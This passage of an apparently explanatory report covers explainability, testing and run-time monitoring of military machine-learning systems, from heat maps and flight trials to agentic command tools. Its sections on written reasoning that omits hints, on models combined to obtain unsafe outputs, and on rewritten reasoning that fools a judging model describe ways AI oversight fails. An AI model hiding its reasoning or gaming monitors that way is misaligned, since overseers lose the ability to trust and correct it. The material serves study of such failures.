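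Heat maps also show which pixels were influential, but not how the network used them. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Rudin, who compared two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. The maps looked almost the same, although one showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute.

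A counterfactual states what change to the input would have altered the label. The toy detector stops reporting the caged tank if the strength of the bars falls from 1 to 0.4. The cattle truck scores only 1.02, so the detector stops reporting it if the strength of the bars falls to just 0.96. Anyone with a copy of the network can check such a statement by running it on the changed input. With photographs, though, the smallest change that alters a label is often a faint pattern that means nothing to a person, like the changes that made networks label school buses as ostriches. Engineers get more useful answers by trying changes that could happen in practice, such as putting grass under the tank instead of sand.

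Engineers can also build a model whose rule people can read. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first scores a fixed list of concepts, such as tracks, turret and wheels, and a simple formula turns those scores into a label. A reviewer could then see that the model had found "tracks" on a cattle truck, and correct that score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that such models often lose accuracy when the list is incomplete. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information past the list, but people can't read that information. An ordinary network still does the step from pixels to "tracks", so people can't read that step either. A good decoy also has tracks and a turret, so the model could score those concepts correctly and still mislabel it.

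Other researchers analyse the numbers inside an ordinary network to find the intermediate steps between input and output. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The munition's image classifier writes no text, so written reasoning matters mainly for planning aids and for newer models that handle both images and text.

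### Heat maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and redrawing the map each time. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. Gradient maps changed this much, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, although the network's labels had become meaningless.

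The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its strokes explained the label.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture and needs no training. A map like this could outline a tank even if the network relied on the sand around it. Some other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several parts of the network, the map for one photograph still showed a recognisable bird, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map.

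A later test on chest X-rays produced different results. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested whether the map from a randomised network differed from the original at least as much as maps of two different X-rays usually do. GradCAM and both guided methods passed. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the network, the images and how much change the test requires. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied Adebayo's procedure to an image model designed so that people can see what each patch contributes, and the model's maps also changed markedly.

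Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it highlights the real cause. A more direct test removes the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the score falls, or adds them to a blank input and measures how quickly it rises. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports both measures for eight methods on models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, the scores for adding parts ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, where higher is better. VTRACE, the best method overall, led in nine of twelve comparisons. These tests are limited because an image with half its parts missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

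### Tracing the steps inside a network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million "features", each rarely active and often corresponding to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They then mapped which features drove which others. According to the map, the model got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

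The researchers checked the map on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because changing the proposed cause changed the answer as the explanation predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they call their published examples a biased sample. *ADAG* (2026) automates part of the work by having a language model describe the traced steps, and tests this on questions about capitals and on harmful medical advice. The field has no agreed benchmarks, according to Barez and colleagues, and researchers judge different methods by different measures, so it is hard to say how far the success rate has risen since Lindsey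 and colleagues' study.

The methods in their November 2026 survey explain only part of what a model does. Training the replacement features for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, which makes it impractical for the largest models. The munition's network is far smaller, but researchers developed most current methods for language models, and there are still few large studies of modern image networks. Small networks can also be hard to explain. Three teams in turn explained how small networks learn a type of algebra, and each later team found the earlier explanations incomplete.

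A probe takes less work. It is a small classifier that engineers train to detect one property, such as the presence of sand, from the values inside the network. If the probe works, the network contains information about sand, but the network may not use that information to recognise tanks. Probes can also learn shortcuts. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning but had picked up differences in task format.

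Barez and colleagues warn against concluding too much from a search that finds no fault. If analysts examine 30% of a network's computations, a fault may still be in the other 70%. Internal analysis might therefore reveal that the munition's network relies on sand, but it cannot yet rule out every fault of that kind.

### Written reasoning that leaves out a hint

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark favouring one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

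Young ran a similar experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It was 53.9% when the hint appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people. A planning aid that learns what the commander thinks might therefore argue for the same view without mentioning the commander. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so an operator who sees only the answer could miss the hint. All these figures depend on who or what judges the text. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

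Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. When they replaced the written reasoning in these cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

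They also asked for the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in hidden data or visual marks. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is reasonable, but an incomplete explanation can still be a serious problem. An operator will usually read one explanation rather than 16, and an investigator may need the cause it left out.

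### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and Wood credits the agency's projects with much of the field's growing visibility. According to Wood, the field aims to make models easier to explain without losing much performance, and to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage them. If trust is appropriate, people should accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice.

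Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations have this effect, in studies with 1,626 online workers. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test, while an AI system recommended answers. The researchers chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. In most earlier studies, the system was much more accurate than people, and although explanations seemed to help, people would have done better still by always accepting its answer.

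On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when the system showed its recommendation and a confidence score, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks, even when an expert had written them.

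The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, because it made them more likely to accept the advice. On the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes there were obvious, so participants learned to rely on it less. They also showed participants arguments for a second answer whenever the system had low confidence. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

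The participants were online workers, and a soldier who knows the terrain might notice mistakes they would miss. But the experiment was easier than combat in several ways. Participants took about 17 seconds per review, learned at once whether they had been right, and could not earn the accuracy bonus by simply following the system. The munition's operator may have less time and may never find out what it hit.

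### Helping engineers and helping operators

An engineer can use an explanation that may be wrong, because the engineer can test it. Suppose heat maps highlight the ground in 30 of 100 photographs of tanks, which suggests that the network relies partly on the ground to recognize them. The engineer can run the network on pictures of tanks on grass and tractors on sand, and drop that explanation if the labels are right. An operator watching the munition begin its dive sees one map of one vehicle and has no time for such a test.

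For this reason, Wood argues that explainability mainly serves designers and troubleshooters. Many autonomous weapons follow simple rules and do not need special methods to explain them. If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the flight, and an explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might meet. If a human does supervise it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality, or assume that an operator trained on one explainable system can safely supervise another.

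Wood would rather have operators train closely with one system. The handler of a combat dog cannot read its mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave. The handler can therefore predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who has never worked with it. In 1988 a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines rather than a lack of explanations.

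The beer and logic experiments support the warning about short explanations. The argument is less convincing for decisions made before launch. A commander planning the day's flights has more than a few seconds to think, and would benefit from knowing that the network mistakes tractors on sand for tanks. Engineers can turn a finding like this into an instruction, so the commander doesn't need to see a heat map. Wood accepts that knowing why a weapon selects certain targets may help soldiers learn faster when to use it.

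The comparison with dogs is also limited because a handler can watch a dog's posture and sniffing, while a classifier may give the same score to a tank and to a tractor it has mislabelled as a tank. One advantage of frozen networks over dogs is that an army can pool the experience of all the operators who use the same version.

### Practical judgement and rare failures

Wood and Andrew Rebera take the idea further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Experienced soldiers often see what matters in a situation without being able to state a rule for it. The paper argues that they can learn to judge an opaque system in the same way, by learning what it does well and how to tell when it is near its limits, much as people get to know a new colleague.

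The paper's default is still not to deploy such systems. It treats judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. In its main example, a commander faces an enemy build-up and expects to be overwhelmed if another front opens. She should first look for a simpler system or a subordinate with time to spare. She may hand tasks to an opaque system only if she could not otherwise make the remaining decisions well, and she can limit it to something narrow, such as intercepting missiles. Commanders who do not know what mistakes a system might make should not use it, and superiors should take the decision away from commanders who judge badly.

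The paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiment. According to the paper, a commander who has delegated only what was necessary should end the day with almost no judgement left. This rule looks risky because it leaves little in reserve for a surprise attack that evening.

Practical judgement is less useful for rare failures. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 engagements. An operator who has seen 300 engagements has a 74% chance of never having seen this mistake. Until the mistake occurs, the operator only learns to trust the weapon. Practical judgement works better for failures that are common in recognisable conditions, such as tractors with hay wagons at harvest time.

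Explanations do not solve this problem either. Engineers can look for suspicious patterns before anything goes wrong, but they will miss any that do not appear in their test images. An explanation shown during a rare mistake could even make the operator more likely to accept the mistake. The most dependable protection is a limit that works without anyone recognising the failure, such as a small search area or a short flight. The 2026 paper recommends such limits for commanders who know little about a system.

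### When the weapon is updated often

If new weights arrive every month, the 300 engagements that an operator remembers may cover several different networks. In Wood's comparison, this would be like replacing the dog every month with another that looked the same. Each update may also cause negative flips, and the operator would have no outward sign of which vehicles they affect.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* acknowledges that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it. Operators then have even less chance to get to know it. Wood's 2024 argument does not cover weapons that learn during use. Armies could preserve more of their operators' experience by updating models less often, telling operators which stored test photographs the new version labels differently, and letting them practise with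 each new version.

An explanation made for one version of a network may also be false for the next. Before its update, the toy detector responded only to tracks. Afterwards, bars contributed more than half of the caged tank's score. Explanations of a network's internal workings can also become false, according to Barez and colleagues, because different components can take over a task while the behaviour stays the same. A probe trained at one stage of a network's training works less well at another. *From Interpretability to Control* cites a proof by Bakman and colleagues that testing a model's outputs before an update cannot guarantee that the model will still be aligned afterwards.

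The work needed to renew an explanation depends on the method:

| Explanation | What engineers have to do after an update |
|---|---|
| Heat map | Draw it again with the new weights, which is cheap |
| Counterfactual | Run the new network on the same changed images, also cheap |
| Concept bottleneck | Read the new formula and test again how well the network detects each concept |
| Traced internal steps | Repeat much of the tracing and the interventions, which can be expensive |
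| Written reasoning | Measure again how often it leaves out an influence |

Models from one developer can differ greatly in how often their written reasoning mentions the hint. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 39% of cases in the 2025 experiment, and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9% of cases in Young's experiment, though the two experiments were not identical.

An explanation can look the same after an update even if the network's labels have changed. The guided heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment barely changed when random numbers replaced all the weights, so they would probably look much the same after any update.

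The old explanation is still valid for the old version, which is another reason to keep a copy of each version. If the weapon learned in flight, the copy would have to be made at the moment of the attack.

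## Trials and test programmes for military systems

Armed forces can test learned systems in conditions much closer to war than those in a laboratory, but they publish little about the results. The fullest public record comes from the United States and includes a target-recognition test that went badly and six years of trials in which learned agents flew fighter aircraft, at first only in simulation.

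### The 2021 target-recognition test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for finding missiles in sensor data. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. On the data from the second sensor, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%.

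The program's false confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. A weapon can hold fire when its scores are low, but this program's scores were usually high even when it was wrong. If the munition's network behaved the same way, its threshold of 0.9 would let most of the wrong labels through, and about three in four of its dives would be at the wrong target.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the poor result. Simpson also did not say how many images were used, so the 25% figure is rough. A current network would probably do better on the same data, but accuracy in the 2025 radar experiment depended heavily on the random starting weights, which suggests that a change of sensor data is still a problem.

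The usual remedy is to collect more varied data. Makers of driverless cars can do this easily because pedestrians and streetlights are common. An air force may have many overhead images but few from other angles, and it cannot photograph an enemy's missiles whenever it likes. Developers therefore often train models on artificial images, as in the radar experiment.

### Simulated dogfights in 2020

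DARPA's work on air combat began with a competition. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams trained agents to fight one-on-one in simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The agent had learned from billions of practice fights against 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

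The simulation favoured the agent in several ways. The agent received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, whereas a pilot in a real fight has to keep finding the opponent. To score, an aircraft only had to hold its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, so the agent never had to learn when to fire. The simulation also left out a training rule that keeps aircraft at least 500 feet apart. Both sides routinely broke that limit, but the pilot had spent years learning to respect it and felt that the agent exploited the habit.

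The organisers did not let the agents learn during the event, while the pilot could adapt. After only four fights, the pilot began probing a weakness that earlier versions of the agent had. In the fifth, he led the agent down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier agents had flown below that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but the company had corrected the fault before the final. The agent stayed above the limit and won.

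Five straight wins are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 45%, even against the same pilot using the same tactics. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said that pilots never trust simulation alone (Fortune, 2020).

### Learned agents in a real fighter

In December 2022 AI agents in DARPA's ACE programme flew a real aircraft for the first time, according to the agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights, and an agent had fought practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

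More than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed across the 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. Crews loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes loaded them after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The magazine says all 21 flights took place before the dogfights, but the base includes the dogfights in that total.

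Rapid change is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, but it means that the 21 flights did not all test the same system. They provide more evidence about the team's method of producing and checking new versions than about how any one version would behave over a hundred fights.

The team had no formal proof that the agents would obey safety rules. Instead, it trained and tested them against written requirements, including collision avoidance, combat training rules and a clear line of fire. The engineers had to add such requirements deliberately. In the earlier simulations, nothing discouraged an agent from overloading the airframe, and they added that limit only before the live flights.

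A much older system of "safety trips" protected the aircraft from whatever the agents did. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Test Pilot School had used the trips for over two decades and left them unchanged. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet rated the risk of each flight as no higher than in normal F-16 flying. The school could give that rating without being able to predict the agents' manoeuvres because the trips worked the same way for any agent. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

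Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials refused to reveal who won, citing national security. But Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters, the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Without the score or the test design, outsiders cannot tell how much of that success came from the agent and how much from the way the test was set up.

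### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 the X-62A flew again in a project called Have Remy, in which agents tried to evade simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simulators whose conditions varied at random, hoping that the range of conditions would include those of the real aircraft. Students at the Test Pilot School then tested at least five of the best agents in about six flights, according to Aerospace America.

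The agents mostly rolled and turned as fighter pilots would, but some manoeuvres were unfamiliar. One agent that wanted to go left banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats. A pilot's experience of other pilots was therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do, and running a copy of it in simulation was a better one. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the students had watched the agents in a realistic simulator beforehand, and that engineers could recreate in simulation what the agents had done in the air.

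The participants tested whether skills learned in simulation carried over to a real aircraft, and concluded that they did. They were not trying to measure how often the agents escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points (separate planned exercises), but its engineers were also updating the software within hours, so the exercises may not all have tested the same version.

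*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the first of these limitations in April 2026 with a trial called HAVE HEAT, in which an agent received live data from an infrared sensor and steered the X-62A towards a real T-38 training jet. It flew 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026)).

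A Lockheed Martin vice-president said the trial showed the AI working "effectively and reliably" (Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026)). The company does not say how many attempts failed or describe how the T-38 flew. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded with unchanged software, the true failure rate in those conditions could be as high as one in ten.

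### What the flights leave untested

| Trial | Information the agent received | Opponent | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Exact state of both simulated aircraft | One pilot in a virtual-reality headset | 5–0 to the agent |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Largely simulated sensor data | Pilots in real F-16s | No unsafe flying; score secret |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated missile | Skills carried over; no escape rate |
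| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Live infrared data | Real T-38 | 27 intercepts; no count of failures |

The 2023 dogfights added real aircraft and HAVE HEAT added live sensor data, but in every trial the organisers had already chosen the opponent. The agents had to fly well against it but did not have to decide whether it was an enemy, the task that went wrong in the 2021 test.

Safety precautions also keep many surprises out of a test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the precautions for a flight test of a neural-network controller. The planners intended to prepare every scenario in advance, script some of them, and run each one in simulation first. These precautions are responsible when an aircraft carries a crew, but they mean that the flights test situations someone has already thought of.

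An enemy would try to create situations that the trials did not cover. The program that beat KataGo at Go had practised against a frozen copy of it, and none of these accounts describes an opponent with that advantage. A pilot who meets an agent a few times under agreed rules is a much weaker test. Companies and air forces also have reasons to announce successes and keep failures secret. Simpson's disclosure shows that officials sometimes report a failure, but outsiders cannot work out a failure rate from the cases that reach the press.

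### How a run-time monitor works

The X-62A's safety trips are a run-time monitor, meaning simpler, checkable software that watches a learned component and overrides it when it leaves set limits. The trips disconnect the component abruptly. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor that takes over gradually, so an aircraft can fly close to its limits without repeated interruptions.

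Their method needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a limit that software can calculate, and a backup manoeuvre that always leads back to safety. For the munition, the limit could be the edge of the operator's box and the backup manoeuvre a tight turn towards the centre. Ten times a second, the monitor would go through four steps:

1. It reads the munition's position, speed and heading from instruments that do not depend on the camera or the network.
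2. It calculates the path the munition would follow if the backup turn began now.
3. It finds the smallest distance between that path and the edge of the box. This is the margin.
4. It passes on the network's steering command if the margin is large, mixes in more of the backup command as the margin shrinks, and uses only the backup command when the margin reaches zero.

The mixing in the last step follows a simple formula, in which λ rises from 0 to 1 as the margin disappears:

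*command = (1 − λ) × network's command + λ × backup command*

Suppose the munition flies at 30 metres per second, turns in a circle with a radius of 100 metres, and is heading straight for the edge. Once it starts to turn, it will move 100 metres closer before it flies parallel to the edge. A half-second delay adds 15 metres, and the designers allow 10 more for errors in the measured position. The turn must begin at least 125 metres from the edge. When the munition is 400 metres from the edge, the margin is 275 metres, and the network steers freely.

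Singletary and colleagues rely on a theorem that an aircraft with a margin of zero or more can always stay within its limits by flying the backup manoeuvre. The theorem holds whatever the source of the original commands, so retraining, a change of memory or even online learning does not invalidate the guarantee.

The monitor depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If the designers left out wind, a tailwind of 10 metres per second could carry the munition more than 50 metres past the edge of the box, even though the monitor worked as programmed. The monitor also depends on accurate instruments. An enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals can shift the munition's measured position, and the monitor will then enforce the box in the wrong place.

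The researchers tested the monitor on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, area and the force of turns. A human pilot flew the aircraft and sometimes tried to break the limits, but the monitor kept the aircraft within them every time. These flights are good evidence but not a full substitute for a test with an agent, which might produce rapid sequences of commands that no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a related monitor supervised a neural-network controller. After the researchers tuned the monitor, it kept the aircraft within its limits.

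HAVE HOLIDAYS, a second Air Force programme on the X-62A, followed in April 2026. The Air Force installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits (Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The Air Force's account includes no results for those rules.

### What a monitor can and cannot limit

A monitor can enforce anything that it can measure and compare with a number:

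| Limit | What the monitor checks on the munition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The predicted path and point of impact lie inside the box | Who else is in the box |
| Time | A dive that takes 15 seconds starts no later than 39 minutes 45 seconds after launch | Whether civilians have arrived since launch |
| Speed | Airspeed stays within the range in which the munition can turn safely | Whether it is flying towards a tank or a bus |
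| Number of attacks | The count of dives stays below a maximum | Whether each dive is at the right vehicle |

A limit on the number of attacks matters only for a group of munitions, because each munition can attack only once. If a unit launches 20 munitions and wants at most five attacks, the munitions could share a count by radio, but the enemy may jam the link. Putting warheads in only five of them sets the same limit without communication.

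Limits on the number of munitions, the area and the time cap the damage even if the network is wrong about everything. A commander who launches one munition into an area of one square kilometre for five minutes knows that it will attack at most one target, within that area and time. That may be all the predictability the commander needs in open country that civilians have left, but the possible damage is still too great if there is a hospital in the area.

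The monitor cannot check whether a vehicle is really a tank because nobody can write down in numbers what every tank looks like. Formal verification fails for the same reason. Designers can add rough checks, such as cancelling a dive if a rangefinder measures the target as shorter than six metres. This would protect most cars but not the cattle truck, which is about as long as a tank. A second neural network could check the first one's labels, but it would also make errors, probably including some of the same ones.

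A munition also needs a safe fallback after an override. The X-62A hands control to a pilot, but a munition low on fuel can only disarm itself and come down, preferably in a place its designers chose beforehand.

### Claims, evidence and an argument

Test and evaluation combines trials, laboratory results and the limits that monitors enforce into what engineers call an assurance case. Kapusta and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. For the munition, one small part of such a case might be:

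- *Claim:* version 3 of the network mislabels fewer than 2.4% of vehicles on open roads in this region, in summer daylight.
- *Evidence:* version 3 mislabelled 100 of 10,000 test photographs.
- *Argument:* the photographs are a random sample from the same region, season, altitude and type of camera, nobody used them in training, and every fielded munition carries version 3.

An argument can fail even when its evidence is accurate. In the 2021 test, good results with one sensor viewing at a slant gave no reason to expect good results with another sensor viewing from above. Writing the argument down makes such a gap easier to spot before anyone relies on the system.

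An assurance case can also expose questions that no department covers. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot, although neither has tested whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera can make it move dangerously. In the assurance case, the claim that the robot resists such patterns would have no supporting evidence.

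In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) see the argument as the weak point for a newer class of system, AI agents built on large models. These agents plan tasks, choose their own information sources, use software tools and pass work to other agents. Armed forces want them to help commanders. In June 2026 the US military announced Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options.

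### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions:

| What established testing assumes | How agent systems weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
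| Testers can specify the inputs | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms are fixed | New tools and agents join after approval |
| Repeated runs vary independently around a stable pattern | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays the same | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
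| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other messages that nobody specified |
| An operator can supervise | Decisions come too fast, or in too great a number, to check |

One of their invented scenarios shows why sorting behaviour into classes can fail. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. Each proposal moves one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and examine only the harmless one.

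Their concern about combining parts has some experimental support. They cite a 2024 study in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two language models together, but succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this risk.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support a broad claim, such as that a planning agent will behave acceptably in a campaign. They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature. Testers could show that an agent performs adequately in one defined role, that its sequence of actions was acceptable as well as its final answer, that separate software blocks certain actions, or that its results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. An army might therefore be able to show that an agent cannot send an order without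 an officer's approval, even if it cannot show that the agent's advice is sound.

Even the narrower claims need care. Checking whole sequences of actions is laborious, so testers increasingly have another language model judge them. Richard and colleagues cite work in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

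The review analyses documents and includes no experiment. It infers the weaknesses from how agents and testing methods work, and acknowledges that secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. It excludes classical machine learning, so its conclusion does not apply directly to the munition's image network. With frozen weights and no memory, that network satisfies most of the eight assumptions reasonably well. If it carries memory from one flight to the next, the assumption that evidence lasts becomes doubtful for it too.

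### Testing after fielding

Armies usually retest a system when its version number changes. Richard and colleagues describe how test results can become outdated without a version change. In their example, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and carries it over from one watch to the next. The picture mixes real observations with the agent's own earlier inferences, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. After some weeks, the agent may behave differently from how it did when it passed the tests, even though its recorded software version is the same.

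One remedy is to give test results expiry conditions and make a particular person responsible for acting when one is met. Approval of the munition might lapse after 90 days, at the first snowfall, when the makers fit a new camera, or when enemy crews start using a new kind of decoy, whichever happens first. The responsible officer would then have to order new tests, restrict the munition to conditions the old tests still cover, or withdraw it. Kapusta and colleagues likewise would declare a system acceptable only on condition that checks continue after it is fielded.

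Another remedy is to measure a new baseline, or record of normal behaviour. Testers run the system several times on the same tasks to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, so that they don't mistake this variation for a lasting change. Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen twin, an exact copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and replaying a sample of live inputs through it.

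Every week, engineers could replay 1,000 recent video clips to a reusable drone with the munition's network and a growing memory, and to its twin. Suppose the two respond differently to five clips in the first week and to 60 in the sixth. They have the same weights and are given the same clips, so the memory must be responsible. The engineers could remove parts of the memory one at a time to find the cause, or restore the original memory and lose the useful information the drone had stored. A munition would have to transmit its memory before diving, or the evidence would be lost with it.

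A frozen twin reveals changes in the system but not in its surroundings. If snow makes the network mistake buses for tanks, the drone and its twin will make the same mistakes, and comparing them will show no difference. People therefore still have to label a random sample of recent footage and compare the current error rate with the old one. The original baseline must also stay fixed. Some monitoring software keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, and Richard and colleagues warn that a slow decline can then go unnoticed because each week looks much like the week before.

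Nobody has yet established how large a change should trigger new tests, and Richard and colleagues list this as a main open problem. A threshold that is too low will keep grounding the drone over harmless variation, and one that is too high may let it make many wrong attacks before anyone has to act.

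## What weapons used in war have shown

Armed forces use machine-learning systems in war against enemies who hide, jam signals and set out decoys. No test range fully reproduces these conditions. Most public evidence about these systems comes from manufacturers, officials, journalists and people who examine wreckage.

### What the software does in Ukrainian attack drones

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of the flight, so drone makers have added small computers that can finish an attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

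Such a drone is a machine-learning weapon if a trained model helps to recognise or follow the target, but it is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person selects that target. Full autonomy was still absent from the battlefield, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

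Reports about "AI drones" often run several tasks together, although they go wrong in different ways:

| Task | What the software does | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Compares the ground below with stored pictures when satellite signals fail | The drone arrives in the wrong place |
| Recognition | Labels vehicles, guns or people in the camera picture | It gives a wrong label or misses a camouflaged target |
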